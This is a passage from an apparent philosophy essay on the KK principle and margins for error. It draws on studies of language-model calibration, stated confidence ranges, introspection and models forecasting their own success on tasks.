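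Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model has a reasonable spread of possible answers but works with only one section of it at a time, as if looking through a tunnel. If the section holds 65% of the probability, a 90% range within it covers 0.90 × 65%, or about 59%, and a 99% range covers about 64%. Coverage would level off at 65% however high the requested confidence, which is roughly what happens with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers propose this explanation as an assumption and don't test it separately.

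Some of the misses may be due to errors in the answer key. One of the four sample questions the paper prints is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The key's answer is 10 to the power 13. But Pennsylvania has an area of about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, so the correct answer is about 4 × 10 to the power 14. A model that gave the right range would be marked wrong. Errors like this would also make coverage level off below 100%. They can't explain most of the shortfall, because in 85% to 90% of cases the key's answer was among the numbers that GPT-4o-mini itself made probable.

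### Newer models and other quantities

The models in FermiEval were small and are now old. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 larger or newer models for ranges on 1,000 questions about figures that were not yet in the news when the models' training data ended, such as the silver supply deficit for 2025. The models could search about 320,000 older news articles. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 400 questions about population statistics, from blood pressure to salaries. An earlier experiment, *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025), is closer to Magoo's case. It showed three models photographs of things that are nearly impossible to count, such as a flock of 250 to 280 birds.

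| | What the models estimated | Confidence requested | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Orders of magnitude | 99% | About 65% on average |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Future figures in the news | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Borszukovszki and colleagues | Objects in photographs | 95% | Mostly below 25% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage in QuantSightBench, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the worst. All of these models now have successors, and newer versions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than older ones. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

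Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. Unlike the ranges in FermiEval, these got wider as the requested confidence rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall grew at higher confidence levels. All 11 models also tended to give wider ranges for questions on which their estimates were further off. So the width of a range gave some indication of when an estimate was likely to be wrong, even though it understated by how much.

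Longer reasoning does not reliably improve coverage. In QuantSightBench, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount. Hobor and colleagues found no consistent benefit from more reasoning, which widened the ranges across their models without improving coverage. Using a more capable model did help, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6% coverage and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5%.

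In the counting experiment, the models' best guesses were often reasonably close, but the ranges around them were so narrow that they almost never contained the true number. The models therefore had a poor idea of how far off their guesses might be, which is the mistake that matters here. They also rarely declined to answer, with GPT-4V refusing nine of its 208 requests, Gemini Pro Vision two and Claude 3 Opus none. The exact percentages mean little, because there were only 13 photographs and one of them, of a bamboo grove, had no correct answer.

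In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models for whole probability distributions instead of ranges, and found that the answers were about as informative as five random samples from the real data. This is like estimating the average height of a country's adults by measuring five of them, which is inexact but better than nothing.

### Ninety percent stated, sixty percent observed

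Suppose a model estimates the heights of 100 trees and gives each estimate a 90% range of 20 inches either way. If the model were right about its error, about 10 of the true heights would fall outside their ranges, give or take 3. If 40 do, bad luck is not a plausible explanation. DeepSeek v3.2 is a real case of nearly the same size, with 61.5% of true values inside its ranges.

We can work out the size of the real error if we assume that the estimates are too high as often as too low and that their errors follow a bell curve. On a bell curve, 60% of errors are smaller than 0.84 standard deviations, and 90% are smaller than 1.64. If 20 inches is 0.84 standard deviations, a correct 90% range is 20 × 1.64 / 0.84, or about 39 inches either way, so the model's real error is about twice what it states. On the same assumptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error in QuantSightBench is about 1.3 times what it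 states, and the models that Hobor and colleagues tested were off by a factor of 3 to 17.

So the model doesn't know the exact size of its margin, because "Nine out of ten of my ranges contain the truth" is false, and nobody can know a falsehood. Even when one of its ranges contains the true height, the model doesn't know that it does. It produces false ranges in the same way four times out of ten, so its belief isn't safe. If the model concludes that it knows the tree is from 646 to 686 inches tall, it's wrong about its own knowledge. This isn't a counterexample to KK, which only concerns what an agent does know.

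The model may still know enough for the argument about the tree, which needs only a lower bound on its error. If its error is often as much as 39 inches, it's also often as much as 20 inches, so an estimate of the error that is too low is still a true lower bound. An overcautious model that gave its error as 60 inches would have a false lower bound. Even the narrowest answer that FermiEval allowed, with L and U the same, only places a quantity to the nearest power of ten, so giving it doesn't imply that the model can distinguish 665 from 666.

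A model can give a true lower bound on its margin of error without knowing that the bound is true. If it always added 3% either way, whatever it was looking at, it would be right that it can't judge trees to the inch, but it would have no good reason to think so. Its training text can provide a better reason, because it contains plenty of evidence that nobody can judge the height of a distant tree to the inch by looking. If a model can know things from testimony at all, it can know this, and it follows that the model can't do so either. People learn a good deal about the limits of their own eyes in the same way.

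A defender of KK can also point out that a 90% range doesn't show where the model's knowledge stops. In Stalnaker's interview, Magoo has excluded 99 centimetres. But a model that gives a range of 646 to 686 inches with 90% confidence has not excluded 645, since it allows a 10% chance that the height is outside the range. So even perfect coverage would not show that the model knows which heights it can rule out, and coverage studies don't support an argument like Bacon's, in which Magoo knows that he can't find the edge.

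### Has anyone asked a model for its threshold?

The direct test would be to measure a model's discrimination threshold and then ask the model to estimate that threshold. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this. Cacioli measured three thresholds but did not ask the models about them. One could easily ask Llama by what percentage two numbers must differ before it can reliably tell which is larger, and compare its answer with the measured 20%.

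The closest experiment is in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), which asked models how their accuracy would change as a visual task got harder. Kim and Moon reduced image resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height, and in counting tasks they raised the number of objects from 1–3 to more than 20. At each level the model saw three sample questions and predicted how many out of 100 it would get right. Kim and Moon then measured its actual score.

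All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would drop on counting, and 22 of them predicted they would do about as well with 21 to 50 objects as with one to three. People know that a large crowd is harder to count than a group of three. When the images were blurred or partly covered, most of the models instead predicted too large a drop, often to zero, although guessing on a multiple-choice question would get some answers right.

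In every condition, for nearly every model, the average drop in the other models' accuracy predicted the model's own drop better than its own forecast did. Some of the newest commercial models came closer to matching that average. For blur, noise, compression and covered images, the forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were off by only 2 and 3 percentage points more than the average was, compared with 15 for the open models. These experiments measured accuracy, not the smallest difference a model can detect, but accuracy falls because the differences become too small to see. A model that predicts it will count 40 objects as accurately as two is therefore wrong about how its margin of error grows.

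Kumaran and colleagues measured how accurately a model judged the contrast of image patches, then had it assess those judgements. The model was right on 92.2% of trials. They told it to withdraw an answer unless it believed the answer had at least a 60% chance of being correct. It withdrew 87.7% of its answers, and 91.2% of those had been right. The answers it kept were right 99.95% of the time. So the model was good at telling its better answers from its worse ones, but it misjudged how likely they were to be right, in this case by being too cautious.

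### Belief, or a habit of text

A stated range, which we have so far treated as something like a belief, may not be one. Models train on many texts in which an estimate is followed by "95% CI" and two numbers, one a little lower and one a little higher. A model could learn to write such ranges without having any view about its own error. In that case it wouldn't be overconfident about its margin, and coverage would only measure how well a convention happened to fit its mistakes.

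The questions that Hobor and colleagues used make this a real possibility. One asks for the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness, with "a 95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually refers to the error from interviewing a sample, about three percentage points for a thousand people, not to how little the reader knows about Germans. A model that followed this convention would give narrow ranges even when it was guessing. Hobor and colleagues don't test this explanation. It might partly explain why their coverage figures are so much lower than those in QuantSightBench, where the prompt asks for a "prediction interval", though the questions and models also differ.

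Small changes in a prompt can have large effects. When Qin and Andriushchenko left out the 90% and let the models choose how wide a range to give, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that a model's stated confidence in the same answer shifts with the format of the request, by about as much on a scale from 0 to 100 as on one from 0 to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) varied only whether the answer appeared to come from the model or from the user, and found that this matters too, although it doesn't change the evidence for the answer.

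The strongest evidence for habit comes from *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), in which models wrote out what they saw in an image and how they reasoned about it, then scored their confidence in each part. When the researchers varied what the models had written, Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence scores for vision stayed nearly the same in 64% to 73% of cases. For a version trained to give better-calibrated scores, the share was 70% to 79%. By contrast, a person who noticed that she had been looking at the wrong tree would change her mind about how well she had seen it.

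Michael, BenShushan and Bien found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. We would expect this if a model's stated confidence stayed too close to some usual value. But people show the same pattern, and we don't conclude from it that people have no beliefs about their own reliability.

But all the models in QuantSightBench gave wider ranges for the questions on which their estimates were worse, which a pure habit would not produce. Kumaran and colleagues also found that among images of equal difficulty, a model was more often right when it scored its chosen answer far above the alternative. So a model contains information about its own error, and some of it affects what the model says. Kim and Moon's results for lower resolution suggest that much of it doesn't, since the probability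 a model assigned to its own answers tracked its loss of accuracy more reliably than its forecasts did.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce a different range each time, which raises a further question about whose margin a range describes. Epstein and colleagues think that a model's opinion should take account of the answers it would have given on other occasions, because otherwise it could defend any narrow range by saying that this was what it thought at the time. On their tunnel theory, one could recover proper ranges by asking many times. A 90% range would run from the value below which 5% of the lower ends fall to the value above which 5% of the upper ends fall. If that works, the model's answers together contain a better estimate of its margin than any one of them.

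The weaker form of KK concerns what one is in a position to know, so it would matter there whether the model could do this pooling itself. But pooling only helps with errors that differ from one answer to the next. Hobor and colleagues found that on one set of American health statistics, the median of the models' estimates was 18%, while the true median was 40%. If a model's guesses are all too low in this way, pooling a hundred of them will not show how far off they are.

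## Language models asked whether they will be right, and models told or trained to know their error rate

A model whose guesses are all too low can't discover this by answering the same question a hundred times. But somebody who has compared its guesses with the truth can tell it, so a model may not need introspection to learn how inaccurate it is.

Suppose a user asks a model whether it will multiply two eight-digit numbers correctly without writing out any steps. The model might have self-access, meaning that something in its own state as it reads the question indicates that it has no answer. It might rely on general facts, since its training text often says that language models are bad at long multiplication. Or it might rely on its own record, because somebody tested it on a thousand such problems and then told it the score or trained it on the results. In each case the model would say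 that it will probably be wrong, so a correct forecast doesn't show which of these the model relied on.

Forecasts of this kind can also concern a model's margin of error. A researcher could show a model photographs of two trees that differ in height by an inch and ask for the probability that it will pick the taller one. If the forecast is 50%, and the model picks the taller tree half the time, the forecast correctly reflects the model's inability to see a difference of an inch.

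### Forecasting one's own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and counted how often it was right. They then trained the model to predict this share from the question alone, and called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, their largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86. This means that a question the model gets right has an 86% chance of receiving a higher prediction than a question it gets wrong. Guessing would give 50%.

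Owain Evans pointed out to the researchers that a model asked to name a composite number from 1 to 100 (one above 1 that isn't prime) will be right about three times in four by picking at random. P(IK), the probability the model gives to "I know", would be high for this question even if the model had no idea what a composite number is. So P(IK) doesn't measure whether a model knows that it knows, although it comes closer to doing so than a stated range does.

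Without further training, the forecasts also adjusted to information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The increase is sensible, but it doesn't require self-access, since anyone could see that the article makes the question easy.

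Kadavath and colleagues worried that their model might only be learning which questions are hard for everybody. They took two models of the same design, A and B, that had learned from different collections of text, and compared their forecasts on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. A's average forecast that it would be right was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41% on those only B got right. B's was 48% on the questions only B got right and 41% on A's. General difficulty can't explain why each model was more confident on the questions it got right, but the differences are only five and seven points. The result also doesn't prove self-access, because each model had trained on its own record and could have learned from it, for example, that it does badly on sport.

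### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

One way to distinguish self-access from use of the record is to train a second model on the first model's record. If the first model still predicts itself better, it must be using something that isn't in the record. Kadavath and colleagues tried this with A and B. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made it their main test in *Looking Inward*, but they had the models predict features of their own replies, not whether the replies were correct. For example, a model had to predict the second letter of the reply it would give if asked to complete a certain sentence. Before training, the models did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer to that type of question. The models then trained on 30,000 examples.

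Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict, from an exam question alone, whether one of them would answer it correctly.

| Study | What the models predicted | The model itself | Another model trained on its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Which trivia questions A gets right | 0.863 (ranking score) | 0.863 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | Which trivia questions B gets right | 0.872 (ranking score) | 0.846 |
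| Binder and colleagues | Features of Llama 70B's replies | 48.5% correct | 31.8% |
| Binder and colleagues | Features of GPT-4o's replies | 49.4% correct | 36.6% |
| Binder and colleagues | Whether hints or challenges sway Llama 70B | 74.5% correct | 76.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Whether Llama3-70B answers an exam question correctly | 77.6% correct | 78.2% |

The advantage in predicting features of replies is large, and more data would probably not have removed it, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But the models failed to predict anything about their longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its reply internally and then reading off the feature, which would explain why it succeeds only with short replies. This would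 give the model access to what it is going to say, but not to whether it is true. A model may predict that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia without predicting that this is a mistake.

The result about exam questions is weak evidence that either model knows Llama's limits. Llama3-70B answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions. When the models were also given Llama's answers, the stronger Qwen2.5-72B judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, presumably because it knew more of the correct answers.

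Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, criticise the test itself. A model may predict itself better than another model does merely because it resembles itself more closely than the other model does. They tested 21 open models without giving them any special training. For pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", they measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, then asked it which was better English. The strength of a model's stated preference matched its own probabilities only weakly, with correlations of at most 0.25. It matched the probabilities of a near twin, a model of the same design whose training had started from different random numbers, just as well. A second experiment, on choosing the next word of a text, also found no advantage for the model itself.

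This doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models had trained on their own behaviour. Song and colleagues asked whether self-access appears without such training, and they concede that larger commercial models might do better. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) reports another failure, in which models did no better than chance when asked whether they had written a text at a high or low "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

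Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found that models have some access to whether they will be correct, at least in a weak sense. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's internal activity as it read the question or another model's. On ordinary test sets, the model's own activity was hardly more useful. But the models were right or wrong together on roughly three quarters of the questions or more, so one model's activity could stand in for another's. On questions where only one of the two models was right, a model's own activity gave better predictions for factual questions, by about 5%, but not for mathematics. They suggest that the activity partly reflects whether the model has retrieved the fact. This fits with the six-point difference Kadavath and colleagues found, also on trivia.

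However, the classifier read the activity, and the model may be unable to do so. Similarly, in Williamson's example, even if Nora's brain contained a perfectly accurate image of the clock, she would still have to read it.

Other recent results conflict on whether models have privileged access to themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also claims that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model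 needed less training data to describe itself than another model needed to describe it. With less than 1% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final performance at describing its own internal features. Qwen, describing Llama's features, reached only 24% to 66% of its final performance, which was lower than Llama's.

All these results concern what a model does or how it works. The evidence that a model has self-access to whether it will be *right* consists of small differences on factual questions.

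### Forecasting success on long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, carrying out many steps, such as reading files and running programs, to finish a task. An agent can estimate its chance of success before, during or after the task.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before they tried. Every model was overconfident. Most ranked the tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing would, but newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family. In another experiment, the models fixed bugs in real software and gave a new forecast after every step. Most models' forecasts didn't improve as they learned more about the task, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident.

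Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had a fresh copy of the same model assess work on 100 harder software tasks. The copy could read the files but not run any code. Before the attempt, it saw only the task and the existing software. Afterwards, it also saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code).

| Model | Forecast after seeing the patch | Tasks actually solved | Ranking score before the attempt | Ranking score after it |
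|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Predicting failure every time would have been right on 65% to 78% of these tasks. The forecasts ranked the tasks no better after the attempt than before it, though with so few tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the model more confident. Forecasts made partway through the attempt didn't help much either. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on the tasks that Claude went on to solve.

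Newer models have since replaced all of these, but studies from the second half of 2026 also find overconfidence. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), models' average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, and their success rate was 31%. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success at command-line tasks from the task descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

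None of these forecasts shows self-access. The models could have ranked the tasks by how hard the descriptions sounded, and the studies didn't train a second model to make the same forecasts for comparison. Relying on general facts can also lead different models to the same mistake. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the three models' forecasts before the attempts agreed on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared forecasts were right.

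Like a stated range that is too narrow, an overconfident forecast still implies a true lower bound, in this case on the failure rate. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecast of 73% success implies a 27% failure rate, and it failed more often than that. But Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before the attempts averaged 99%, so they imply a lower bound of only 1%.

### Training a model on its record

A trainer can also reward a model for accurate forecasts. The usual reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose a model succeeds at a kind of task 30% of the time. If it forecasts 30%, its reward is 0.51 when it succeeds and 0.91 when it fails, which averages 0.79. If it forecasts 70%, its average reward is 0.63. Forecasting the true chance of success gives the highest average reward, so overstating that chance lowers it.

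Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used rewards of this kind on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, playing a text game about household chores. The model attempted each task six times and stated its confidence at every step, and its reward depended on how that confidence compared with the outcome of the attempt. The calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The ranking score for the first three steps of an attempt rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the exact reward, but by only 0.02 for a control model rewarded just for stating its confidence in the right format.

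Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the model could not rely on the task's difficulty. Most of the improvement disappeared. The model had learned from its record which tasks it tended to fail, but it was much worse at telling when a particular attempt was going well. In a related experiment on recorded games, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output ranked success better than the trained model did in two of three games. There is therefore little sign that the model was monitoring itself.

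The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that predicting when a model will be right depends mostly on having its record, whether the predictor is that model or another one. They trained a small model on the records of eight models. For each of the eight, it predicted when that model would be right more accurately than a model trained only on that model's record. It was also a better predictor of Llama3-70B's success on exam questions than Llama3-70B's own confidence. An outsider with a model's record can therefore know its limits better than the model itself does, as an optometrist may know more than her patient about what he can read.

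A model trained to forecast its success on one kind of question may forecast poorly on another. When Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model only on its trivia record, its ranking score was 0.93 for arithmetic, but 0.69 for writing short programs and 0.61 for completing stories. It was also badly underconfident on stories, giving low forecasts for almost everything. Training on all these subjects raised the score for stories to 0.85.

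Recent methods seem to transfer better, but not reliably. Three papers from 2026 report that training on one subject helped with another:

- *CALIBER* (2026) went from mathematics to science and trivia questions.
- *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) went from mathematics to factual questions.
- *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) went between mathematics and programming.

These comparisons are mostly with rival methods, so a method can outperform its rivals in a new subject and still be wrong about its error rate there. *CALIBER* reports that calibration outside the training subject remains difficult. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained predictors on models' internal activity and found no stable transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

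### Telling a model its record

The known-margin premise leaves open how the agent comes to know his margin. In Cohen's story about the clock, Magoo learns it from an expert.

Binder and colleagues define introspection so that it excludes anything another model could learn from the same training data. In their example, a model that has learned from many corrections that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers hasn't learned this by introspection. But it may still know it, just as a person may know that they snore because someone told them. The mostly negative results about self-access therefore don't show that the known-margin premise is false of language models.

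Suppose a developer shows a model thousands of pairs of photographs of trees that differ in height by an inch. The model picks the taller tree half the time, and the developer writes in the model's instructions that it cannot tell such trees apart by looking. Assuming again that models can know things from testimony, the model can now know this. Cohen's expert told Magoo about a single look, and the developer's record of thousands of looks supports a claim about a single look too. If the model correctly judges that a 666-inch tree is not 665 inches tall, the judgment is a lucky guess and not knowledge, because the model is wrong about such pairs as often as it is right.

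The model also has to use the information it is given about its errors. Barkan and colleagues tested this with a game that offered a model nine programming tasks, one after another. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for correct work and lost a dollar for incorrect work. The earlier offers and their results stayed in view, and the instructions warned the model that any failure meant it had been overconfident. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed on half of them.

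All the models stayed overconfident, with average forecasts still above 50% at the ninth offer. GPT-4.1's forecasts and decisions hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts only somewhat, but by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half of the work, which is the right share. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion, which leads a model to decline work to avoid losses even when it forecasts that it will probably succeed. Alternatively, the model may have learned more from its failures than its stated forecasts showed.

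Eight results are also a short record. If a programmer starts with a forecast of 75%, and is as sure of it as if she had already seen 15 successes in 20 tries, she should forecast 68% after succeeding in four of her next eight tries. So a forecast that is still too high after eight results may be reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with a record of thousands of tries.

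Xiao and colleagues have some evidence that larger models can use a written record of past answers. They gave Qwen3-32B five questions similar to the one at hand, along with Llama3.1-8B's answers and whether they were correct. Qwen's calibration error when predicting Llama's performance fell from 0.16 to 0.10. The record was Llama's, but a model that can use such a record could presumably use one about itself.

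### What could still prevent knowledge

A true report of a model's error may not give the model knowledge if the report could easily have been false of the case at hand. This can happen because a model's error depends on the subject and on how the question presents it. Cacioli's Llama model, for example, was much worse at comparing numbers in mixed formats than in plain digits. A developer who told it that it couldn't reliably distinguish numbers that differ by 5% would be right about the mixed formats and wrong about the digits. The developer would have to specify which kind of question the report was about, just as Sharon and Spectre's Magoo has to know that his margin applies to what he learns by looking alone.

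Another reason is that the record may belong to an earlier version of the model. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that an update can change both a model's answers and how well its confidence matches them, in which case the old record describes a different model. Binder and colleagues found that even training models to predict their own behaviour changed that behaviour slightly, so they used the new behaviour as the target.

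Self-access might help a model notice such changes. Binder and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to give different replies, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. The model's predictions of its own replies then matched the new ones 35% of the time and the old ones 22% of the time, so they were still far from reliable.

A third difficulty is that confidence can be right on average but a poor guide to any single case. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a simple statistical correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error to 0.01. The correction doesn't change how the model ranks the tasks, so the model's ranking score stayed at 0.58. Similarly, a forecaster who gives every task a 35% chance of success is well calibrated if 35% of them succeed, but she can't tell which ones will.

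The known-margin premise is about a general limit, which a model could know without knowing whether its latest answer is right. But the model has to know every instance of the premise, and an average error rate may hide exceptions. A model that usually can't tell apart heights that differ by an inch might be able to do so for a few heights, perhaps because its training included many photographs of one famous tree. An average over thousands of trees wouldn't reveal this, and the derivation about Magoo fails if it needs even one instance that he doesn't know.

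A much smaller margin, such as a thousandth of an inch, avoids most of these problems. Suppose a 666-inch tree fills a photograph 1,000 pixels high, so that each pixel covers two thirds of an inch. A thousandth of an inch is less than a six-hundredth of a pixel, and a change that small will usually leave every pixel's recorded brightness the same. No model, old or new, could see the difference in the photograph, however the user words the question. A model can work this out from general facts about pictures, without self-access or any record of its own. Dutant pointed out that the argument about the tree also works with steps that small.

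So a defender of KK can't easily say that a language model knows too little about itself to know such a margin. She can still say, with Stalnaker, that the model no longer knows one instance of the margin-for-error principle once it has seen the photograph and made its estimate.
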